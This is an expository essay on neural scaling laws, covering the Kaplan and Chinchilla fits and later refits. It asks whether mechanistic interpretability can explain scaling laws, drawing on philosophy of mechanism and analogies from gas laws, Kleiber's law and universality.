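# Whether interpretability can derive mechanistic principles from neural scaling laws

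## Neural scaling laws and the study of what networks compute inside

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula, usually a power law, that predicts a neural network's loss from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. Developers use these laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to try more than once. The laws were found by fitting curves to measurements, and researchers have not settled why the curves have the shape they do. Mechanistic interpretability is a separate line of research that studies what the components of trained networks compute. Explaining the laws in terms of those components would connect the two fields.

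### Parameters, data, compute and loss

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and their count, N, is the usual measure of size. Most of the networks relevant here are language models, which take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens processed in training.

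Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, which gives the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

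The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 means that the correct token typically received a probability of e^−2, or 14%. No model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words can follow "She was born in". The part of the loss that scaling cannot remove is called the irreducible loss.

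A power law has the form L = k/x^a, where x is a resource such as N. Taking logarithms gives log L = log k − a log x, which is a straight line, so researchers plot these laws on log-log axes. The exponent a sets the line's slope, and the coefficient k shifts it up or down. Every doubling of x removes the same fraction of the loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made such plots famous. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Loss fell with parameter count as N^−0.076 when data were plentiful, with dataset size as D^−0.095 when the model was large, and with compute as C^−0.050 when they divided it optimally between model size and data. These exponents are so small that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%,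 and halving the loss would take some 9,000 times as many parameters. At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, so an explanation of the curve has to hold across many network shapes.

### The Chinchilla formula, worked once

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a single formula to more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

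L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss of the best possible network with only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training that network for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The DeepMind team took the three terms from a standard decomposition of error in statistics, but had to measure the exponents. Results for two-layer networks had suggested that a would be one half, and stochastic optimisation theory allowed b to be at most one half. The fit gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

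Take the model that the team then built, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

- size term: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats

On this fit, nearly seven eighths of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.029 nats, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.018.

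The formula also yields a rule for allocating compute. A fixed compute budget fixes the product ND, and the loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in N or D would reduce it by the same amount, so a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. The best model size therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)), while the reducible loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With a and b of similar size, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the best size grows as C^0.73, which meant that the best use of ten times the compute was a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times the data. DeepMind tested the newer rule with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed it.

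The fitted constants turned out to be inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the same formula. They obtained exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and an irreducible loss of 1.82. Two mistakes explained the difference. The original team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop early. They had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The early stop also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

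For Chinchilla, the refit gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 nats. The total is nearly the same as in the original fit, but the data term is less than half as large and a higher floor makes up the difference. Theories that predict data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 can therefore each match a fit to the same set of experiments.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Exponent for compute | Irreducible loss |
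|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | not in the formula |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 (from the other two) | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 (from the other two) | 1.82 |

### Why the published exponents disagree

Most of the gap between 0.076 and 0.34 comes from leaving out the floor. Suppose the loss L is E + R, where E is the floor and the reducible part R falls as N^−a. The slope of log L against log N is then −a·R/L, so the apparent exponent is the true exponent a multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With the original Chinchilla constants and unlimited data, the apparent exponent is 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, and Kaplan's 0.076 lies in between. This comparison is rough, since the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently, but it shows how one curve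 can yield both numbers. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same effect in six models from the openly published Pythia series, where leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. They point out that a loss with a floor should curve on log-log axes. Only the reducible part gives a straight line, and plotting it requires a very accurate value of E.

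The disagreement over how to spend compute, an exponent of 0.73 against 0.50, has a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a vector. This table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the table is a large share of a small model. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, which gave an allocation exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

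Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated the discrepancy with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up and obtained an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, close to the 0.88 Kaplan had found before correcting for batch size. Counting the compute of the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan's schedule also raised the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) gradually over a fixed period at the start of training, and small models reached their best trade-off before that period ended. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size then gave 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the way the learning rate declines later in training, but matching that decline to each run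 only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues obtained the final 0.50 without any decline.

An exponent can therefore change by a third of a unit because of a bookkeeping convention and a few training settings, which are not properties of language or of what a network has learned.

### What newer fits have added

Since 2025, the debate has shifted from the constants in the scaling formula to its form. The Chinchilla formula adds a size term to a data term, which implies that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and concluded that the benefit of extra data depends on model size. Their formula, Farseer, lets both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with model size. On models outside the fitted range, including one with 25 billion parameters,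 its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Farseer also implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, whereas the usual reading of Chinchilla keeps it near 20.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the additive assumption in *Skaling*. If model size and data contribute separately to the loss, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D must be zero everywhere, whatever form the two terms take. They estimated it from the Farseer training runs and found it non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that more data usually help more when the model is larger. To account for this, they raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, fitted along with the other constants, before adding E. *Skaling* also reports that Farseer's formula was less accurate than the plain Chinchilla form in six of eight comparisons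 when fitted to full grids of runs, but more accurate in all eight when fitted only to a sparse set of low-compute runs. Videau and colleagues used one fitting procedure for every formula, whereas Farseer came with its own, so the difference in fitting may explain some of the conflict with Farseer's results.

Even when the formula is fixed, the data may not determine its constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants in the Chinchilla formula that fit the data at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. When these fits were extrapolated to larger scales, their predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible fit. However,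 better optimisation does not always remove the problem. In a synthetic example, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

A more modest claim than the Chinchilla formula has held up. When one resource is fixed and the other grows, the loss falls towards a floor approximately as a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which can also approach a floor. For growing data, the power laws had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller in every setting they studied; for growing model size, the errors were 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. But when they fitted Chinchilla's data one model size at a time, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some theorists nonetheless hold that the true exponents are universal. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, for example, Liu and Gore (2026) regard 0.28 and 0.37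 as two estimates of one third.

### Looking inside a network

Scaling laws relate a network's size to its performance without describing what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability starts from the activations, the numbers that pass between components while the network processes an input. At each layer of a language model, the activations for one token form a vector, often with thousands of entries.

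A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in this space of activations. If one direction stands for "this text is in French", an activation vector that extends further in that direction represents French more strongly. A circuit is a set of connected components that computes something identifiable. A circuit for closing quotation marks might consist of one component that detects an open quotation and another that uses this signal to make a closing mark more probable.

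Researchers cannot read features off individual neurons because of superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated properties. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular, but three features can share the plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. These features interfere with each other, since a signal of strength 1 along one direction registers as −1/2 along each of the others. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so a layer of that size can hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference, provided that few are active at once.

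The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector x as a short sum drawn from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant vector and the strengths f are zero or positive. In the basic version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a dictionary entry is active and try to name the feature. The features depend on the size of the dictionary and the weight of the penalty, both of which researchers choose, and this dependence becomes more visible as dictionaries grow.

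Finding a feature in this way shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A simple classifier trained on a layer's activations may detect French almost perfectly even if the direction it relies on has no effect on later layers. To learn whether a component matters, a researcher has to intervene by setting its output to zero, or replacing it with the output recorded on a different input, and then measure how the predictions change. If the model stops closing quotations but otherwise behaves as before, the component had a causal role in closing them. Interventions can also mislead, because another component may compensate and hide the effect, or the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training.

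A successful analysis of this kind typically explains one behaviour of one network, whereas a scaling law describes the average loss over all tokens across a family of networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and propose a companion physics, a mathematical theory of how training proceeds and of its aggregate statistics, which they name learning mechanics. They ask why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, and answer, "We still do not know." They describe two ways for theory to proceed, "top-down" from observed regularities and "bottom-up" from first principles. The question here is whether researchers can work top-down, starting from measured scaling laws and using what they find inside networks to infer general principles about the mechanisms that produce those laws,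 or must work bottom-up, first establishing principles about data, architecture and training and then deriving the laws from them.

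## What it takes to explain a regularity by a mechanism

Boyle's law, published in 1662, states that the pressure of a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, which makes it a power law with an exponent of −1. Physicists used the law for about two centuries before they agreed on what produces it, and during that time at least one wrong mechanism yielded exactly the same formula. A wrong mechanism could likewise yield the correct formula for a neural scaling law, so it matters what counts as a law, what counts as a mechanism, and what evidence connects them.

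### Regularities, laws, mechanisms and principles

A regularity is a pattern that recurs in measurements, such as the pairs of pressures and volumes that Boyle recorded. A law states the regularity as a formula and extends it to unmeasured cases. The Chinchilla formula is a law in this sense, although it may fail far outside the range of models used to fit it. A law can be accurate without describing what produces the pattern.

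*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives an influential definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and an end. In the paper's example of a signal passing between neurons, the entities are the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. Each stage produces the next, so the explanation has a gap if nobody can name the activity in one of the steps. On this view, a mechanism can be regular without a law to describe it. For example, proteins bind to regions of DNA in regular ways, but biologists have no law of such binding.

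The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes five competing definitions of a mechanism. It also gives a minimal one that philosophers have broadly adopted, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for a phenomenon. The philosopher James Woodward's version is the most useful for designing experiments. He requires a model of a mechanism to describe how each part behaves, in terms that still hold when someone intervenes on that part. It must be possible to change one part's behaviour without changing how the others behave, and the model must show how the overall output would then differ.

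Every mechanism is a mechanism for some particular phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A circuit that closes quotation marks does not by itself explain a scaling exponent of 0.34, even if every network on the scaling curve contains that circuit. To explain the exponent in terms of circuits, researchers need a mechanistic principle, which is a general statement about mechanisms that holds across many networks and implies the regularity.

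| Term | In a gas | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Boyle's readings of pressure and volume | Measured losses fall along a smooth curve as models grow |
| Law | Pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature | L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b |
| Mechanism | Molecules striking the walls of one vessel | A circuit that closes quotation marks in one model |
| Mechanistic principle | The pressure of any dilute gas is the momentum its molecules deliver per unit of area and time | No agreed example |

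Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a mechanism. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", only working assumptions, such as that circuits implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, a broader one covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two refer to research communities. Some reviews borrow a definition from philosophy. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), for example, uses one by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. The parts of a mechanism also lack agreed definitions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

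*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces a continuous causal chain and could turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanation by general laws. An account of a scaling law has to combine the two, since it must describe causal parts and be general enough to imply a formula for a whole family of networks.

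### Three tests

A model can predict a phenomenon very well without explaining it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver notes that a rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise but does not cause it. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver calls a description of parts that could produce a phenomenon a "how-possibly" model, and a description of the parts that do produce it a "how-actually" model. Following Woodward, Craver adds that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if conditions had been different. Siegel and Craver (2023) warn against treating this interventionist standard and the mechanistic one as rivals.

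These distinctions lead to three tests for any proposed explanation of a scaling law:

1. **Derivation.** The law follows from the mechanism together with independently known facts. Deriving the exponent is a stronger result than deriving only the power-law shape.
2. **Presence.** Measurements inside networks find the proposed parts doing what the explanation requires, without using the loss curve as evidence.
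3. **Intervention.** Changing the mechanism changes the curve as predicted, and changing things the explanation treats as irrelevant does not.

Boyle's law shows why the first test is not enough. In the *Principia* of 1687, Isaac Newton considered a gas of stationary particles in which each particle repels its nearest neighbours with a force c/r, where r is the distance between them and c is a constant. Each particle occupies an area of about r² on any surface through the gas, so the pressure P is (c/r)/r² = c/r³. For N particles in a volume V, 1/r³ is N/V, so PV = cN, which is Boyle's law when N is fixed.

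Now suppose instead that the particles fly about freely in a cubic box of side s, without repelling each other. A particle of mass m moving at speed u towards one wall strikes it every 2s/u seconds and delivers momentum 2mu each time, so it exerts an average force of mu²/s. Dividing by the wall's area s², adding up all N particles and averaging over the three directions gives PV = Nmv²/3, where v² is the mean squared speed. At constant temperature v² is constant, so PV is constant too, which is Boyle's law again.

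Both mechanisms pass the derivation test, and no measurement of pressure and volume at one temperature can distinguish them. Newton saw this difficulty and left it to physics to determine whether gases really consist of such repelling particles. The other two tests, presence and intervention, do distinguish them. In 1920 Otto Stern measured the speeds of atoms in a beam of silver vapour at hundreds of metres per second, which is evidence of presence independent of any pressure reading. Heating a gas is an intervention on v², and PV rises in proportion. In the stationary gas, c would have to rise in the same proportion, for no stated reason.

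In neural networks, the presence test requires evidence that the network uses the information found in it, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a faithful explanation must match the model's activations at each intermediate step as well as its outputs.

Interventions can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions. Interventions are also harder to use on scaling laws, because removing a component from one trained network moves only one point on the curve. To find out whether the exponent changes, researchers have to alter the proposed mechanism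 in networks of different sizes, train them all and refit the curve.

### Two arguments about where to start

Simon and colleagues call the route from observations "top-down" and the route from first principles "bottom-up". In interpretability, however, "bottom-up" often means taking a trained network apart. *UniCog* (2026) uses the term for reverse engineering that begins with basic units such as neurons, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for methods that first isolate a circuit and then interpret it. Tracing a circuit in a trained model is therefore bottom-up in this usage but closer to top-down in Simon and colleagues' terms. Calling the two routes regularity-first and principles-first avoids this confusion.

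The regularity-first argument starts from the measured law:

1. Loss follows a power law across many model sizes, network shapes and datasets, so the cause must be something that these networks share.
2. Most conceivable mechanisms would not produce a power law with the measured exponent, so the law leaves few candidates.
3. Measurements inside networks can show which of the remaining candidates is at work.
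4. Therefore, researchers can infer the mechanism from the law and internal measurements, without first having a general theory of learning.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* takes roughly this approach. It tries to explain the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 by proposing separate sources of error that shrink with a network's width, depth and training time.

The first premise is much more secure for the law's shape than for its exponents, which have changed with fitting procedures and with the way researchers count parameters. Simon and colleagues also caution that most aggregate quantities obey no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right variable, so finding the regularity can itself take some theory. An uncertain exponent also weakens the second premise because it rules out fewer candidate mechanisms. Even when the exponent is known precisely, quite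 different mechanisms can produce the same power law.

The third premise assumes that people can understand what they find inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect a model's computation but cannot be translated into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and leave the class of systems undefined. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without some version of it.

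The weak form may be too weak for scaling laws. Training lowers the loss of a model like Chinchilla from 10.8 nats, the loss from uniform guessing, to about 2. If researchers understood the mechanisms behind 90% of that improvement, the unexplained 10% would be almost 0.9 nats. On the original fit, only about 0.25 nats of Chinchilla's loss still shrinks with scale. Researchers could therefore understand most of what a model does and still miss everything that determines the slope of its scaling curve.

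*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites a 2025 result that circuits and high-level algorithms correspond many-to-many, so neither starting from candidate algorithms nor starting from circuits identifies a single interpretation. Internal measurements may therefore be consistent with several interpretations, even if each is understandable.

The principles-first argument begins from such problems:

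1. Many mechanisms produce the same power law, so the law cannot single out one of them.
2. To choose among them, researchers must measure something inside the network, and deciding what to measure requires a theory of the right units.
3. The loss curve does not supply that theory.
4. Therefore, a theory of data, architecture and training must come before any inference from the law to a mechanism.

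Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the second premise with the example of sparse autoencoders. Using one means assuming that features are directions in activation space and that few are active at once. Some versions also require assuming that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If researchers use sparse autoencoders to count the features in networks of different sizes, these assumptions affect the count.

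But these premises show only that researchers need some hypothesis about the units, not that they need a theory from which the loss curve follows. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test and revise. In studies of the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode task variables from the activity of many neurons after excluding the neurons that responded selectively on their own. They had no theory of how the cortex learns, but they could still tell that single neurons were too narrow a unit.

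Sharkey and colleagues also think that interpretability can make progress with imperfect concepts. They add that existing theories of why networks generalise either have not produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers can easily use or have not been successfully connected to interpretability. Those who argue that theory must come first expect it to provide the units, but it has not yet done so.

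### Three historical cases

Simon and colleagues list Kepler's and Boyle's laws among many that scientists found empirically and only later understood. Kepler reported in 1619 that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². If T² grows as r^n, this acceleration varies as r^(1−n), so Kepler's value of n = 3 gives 1/r². Only one force law is consistent with this exponent, which is the kind of result that proponents of the regularity-first argument hope for.

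It does so only because the relation between force and motion was already available. Newton and his contemporaries had worked it out largely from pendulums, collisions and falling bodies, without needing a theory of planets. The Moon then provided an independent check. It is about 60 Earth radii away, so an inverse-square force should accelerate it at 1/3,600 of the rate of a stone falling near the ground, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and orbital period gives the same figure. Newton's theory also corrected Kepler's law by making T² depend slightly on the planet's mass, which makes a difference of about 0.1% for Jupiter. But Newton did not identify what transmits gravity, so he had inferred a deeper law from Kepler's law but not a mechanism in the sense of Machamer and colleagues.

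Physicists did eventually find the mechanism behind the gas laws, but the pressure–volume curve did little to help them choose it. Daniel Bernoulli published a derivation from moving particles in 1738, and most physicists, many of whom thought heat was a fluid, ignored it for about a century. Opinion changed in the mid-nineteenth century, after experiments showed how heat and mechanical work convert into each other. James Clerk Maxwell then calculated that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. A thinner gas has fewer molecules to carry momentum, but each travels farther between collisions, and the two effects cancel. The result surprised Maxwell, but he confirmed it by swinging discs in air at different pressures. The decisive evidence came from phenomena other than the law the theory was meant to explain. A good theory of neural scaling should likewise predict something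 besides the loss.

Kleiber's law is a reason for the principles-first side to be cautious. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the resting metabolic rate of mammals grows roughly as body mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Earlier researchers had predicted an exponent of 2/3 because animals lose heat through their surface. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived 3/4 from the geometry of blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch repeatedly to reach the whole body, that the smallest vessels are the same size in every animal, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump blood.

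The derivation assumes that every vessel splits into n smaller ones. To fill three-dimensional space, each branch must be shorter than its parent by a factor of n^(1/3). To keep the total cross-section constant, which minimises wasted energy in large vessels, each must be narrower by a factor of n^(1/2). Because the total cross-section is the same at every level of branching, blood volume depends mainly on the longest vessels. If there are K capillaries, their combined cross-section is proportional to K and the length of the longest vessel is proportional to K^(1/3), so blood volume is proportional to K^(4/3). Since blood volume is proportional to body mass and metabolic rate is proportional to K, metabolic rate grows as mass to the power 3/4.

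The measured exponent was itself in doubt. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammals, corrected for body temperature, digestive state and evolutionary relatedness, and obtained 2/3. Five years later Van Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana showed that the branching model gives exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large networks. Over the size range of mammals, it predicts 0.81. The derivation of 3/4 had therefore matched a disputed measurement by using an approximation that did not hold for mammals. The metabolic estimates of 2/3 and 3/4 differ by about 12%, while the two published fits of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, differ by about a third.

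### Laws that hold because the details do not matter

Both arguments assume that the exponent comes from particular mechanisms, but some laws hold regardless of most details of the parts. If a walker takes n independent steps forwards or backwards, with an average of zero and a typical (root mean square) length s, the typical distance from the start is s√n. The exponent is 1/2 whether the length of each step comes from a coin toss, a die or a bell curve.

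Renormalisation, a technique from physics, shows why. It repeatedly replaces each group of small parts with a single larger part and rescales the result. Here, each pair of steps x₁ and x₂ becomes one step, (x₁ + x₂)/√2. This keeps the variance the same but halves the excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. After ten rounds, each step combines 1,024 original steps and has 1/1,024 of the original excess kurtosis. Other departures from the bell curve shrink too. The typical length s stays the same, but it affects only the coefficient.

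Physicists use more elaborate versions of this procedure to explain why very different materials have the same exponents. Just below the temperature at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as a power of the distance to that temperature. The exponent is about 0.33 for many fluids, and certain magnets lose their magnetisation with the same exponent. These materials form a universality class because they share the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of their interactions. The chemistry of their molecules does not affect the exponent.

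In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman uses such cases to distinguish asking why a particular system shows a pattern from asking why many different systems show the same pattern. Following every molecule in a tank of xenon might answer the first question, but it would give no reason to expect the same exponent in carbon dioxide. Answering the second requires showing that the differences between xenon and carbon dioxide are irrelevant. If neural scaling laws are like this, a circuit-by-circuit account of a language model, however accurate, would be the wrong kind of explanation for the exponent, though it could still help explain the coefficient. Explanatory optimism would also matter less, because explaining the exponent would not require understanding the individual features.

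Universality can still be tested if its proponents specify which properties define the class. For the random walk, one such property is that the steps have finite variance. If the probability of a step longer than x falls only as x^−1.5, the variance is infinite and the distance grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). To run the corresponding test on neural networks, researchers would change many supposedly irrelevant details and check that the exponent stays the same, then change a defining property and check that the exponent changes.

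Liu makes a claim that could be tested this way. Liu attributes a training exponent of 1/3 to the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, combined with cross-entropy loss and fairly predictable next tokens. If so, power-law patterns in the data should not affect the exponent. Simon and colleagues, by contrast, observe that the measured exponents do not look like simple fractions and that researchers widely attribute them to structure in the data.

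They also mention a second analogy for universal behaviour, convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. If networks behave alike because similar data have led them to similar internal solutions, those solutions could be part of the explanation, and it would make sense to use interpretability to look for them. In a fluid near its critical point, by contrast, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules from the shared exponent.

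## Why the same power law fits many mechanisms

A power law can arise from adding up many small improvements, none of which follows a power law itself. The exponent then depends on how the improvements are distributed, and we can't infer from the total how the network makes each one. This is a problem for the regularity-first argument, which assumes that few mechanisms would produce a power law with the measured exponent.

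### Gradual and sudden learning give the same curve

Suppose the reducible loss is a sum of parts numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Part k initially contributes 1/2^k, and a network needs about 4^k units of training time to learn it. If learning is gradual, each part decays exponentially, so part k contributes e^(−t/4^k)/2^k at time t. If learning is sudden, part k contributes its full 1/2^k until time 4^k and nothing afterward.

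| Training time | Loss if every part decays gradually | Loss if every part vanishes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.240 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.638 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
| 64 | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.080 | 0.063 |

From time 4 onwards, every quadrupling of training time halves the loss in both columns, so both exponents are 1/2. The coefficients differ (1.28 and 1), but researchers fit the coefficient to the data anyway. Between the listed times, the loss in the sudden version falls in steps, but with thousands of parts at closely spaced times, the steps would be too small to see.

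The result does not depend on these two shapes. Let the parts that take about time T to learn have total weight proportional to T^−(1+a), and let g(t/T) be the fraction of such a part that remains at time t. Substituting u = t/T gives

L(t) ∝ ∫ T^−(1+a) g(t/T) dT = t^−a ∫ u^(a−1) g(u) du

The last integral is a constant, so the shape g affects only the coefficient, as long as g falls faster than u^−a. The same calculation works with parameters or data in place of time.

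Theorists have proposed both kinds of sum. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) divides the error into smooth components that shrink gradually as data accumulate. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) divides it into quanta, discrete skills that a network either has or lacks. Visible steps in the error would not prove that it is made of quanta, because many gradual components can produce a step if they start to shrink at the same time. This happened in one of Bordelon and colleagues' experiments with 20-dimensional data, where the error dropped sharply near 20 and 210 training examples, the numbers of linear and quadratic patterns in such data. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions, smoothed out the drops.

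### The data-manifold account

A network's inputs may have thousands of coordinates, but the variation that matters for its task may have far fewer. A crumpled sheet of paper fills part of a three-dimensional room, yet two numbers locate any point on it. Such a surface is a manifold, and the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it is its intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that larger networks divide the data manifold into smaller regions:

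1. Dividing a d-dimensional unit cube into cubes of side s produces s^−d of them. If each needs a fixed number of parameters, s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, compute piecewise linear functions. Within a small cube, a smooth function departs from its best linear approximation by an amount proportional to s².
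3. Squared error grows as the square of this departure, and so does cross-entropy close to its minimum. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

The exponent is 4/d for a typical smooth function. It can be larger if the function has structure that makes it easier to approximate, so 4/d is a lower bound.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training student networks to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the students' final-layer activations by comparing each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far as the first for a fraction 2^−d of points. The estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. They then added the outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, one three-dimensional and the other six-dimensional. The measured dimension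 was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent depended only on the larger, as they had predicted for a network that can learn the two functions separately. In this artificial setting, the account passes the derivation test because it implies the exponent, and the intervention test because changing the teachers' inputs changed the exponent as predicted. It passes the presence test only in part, because the activations showed the manifold's dimension but not whether the students divide it into smaller regions.

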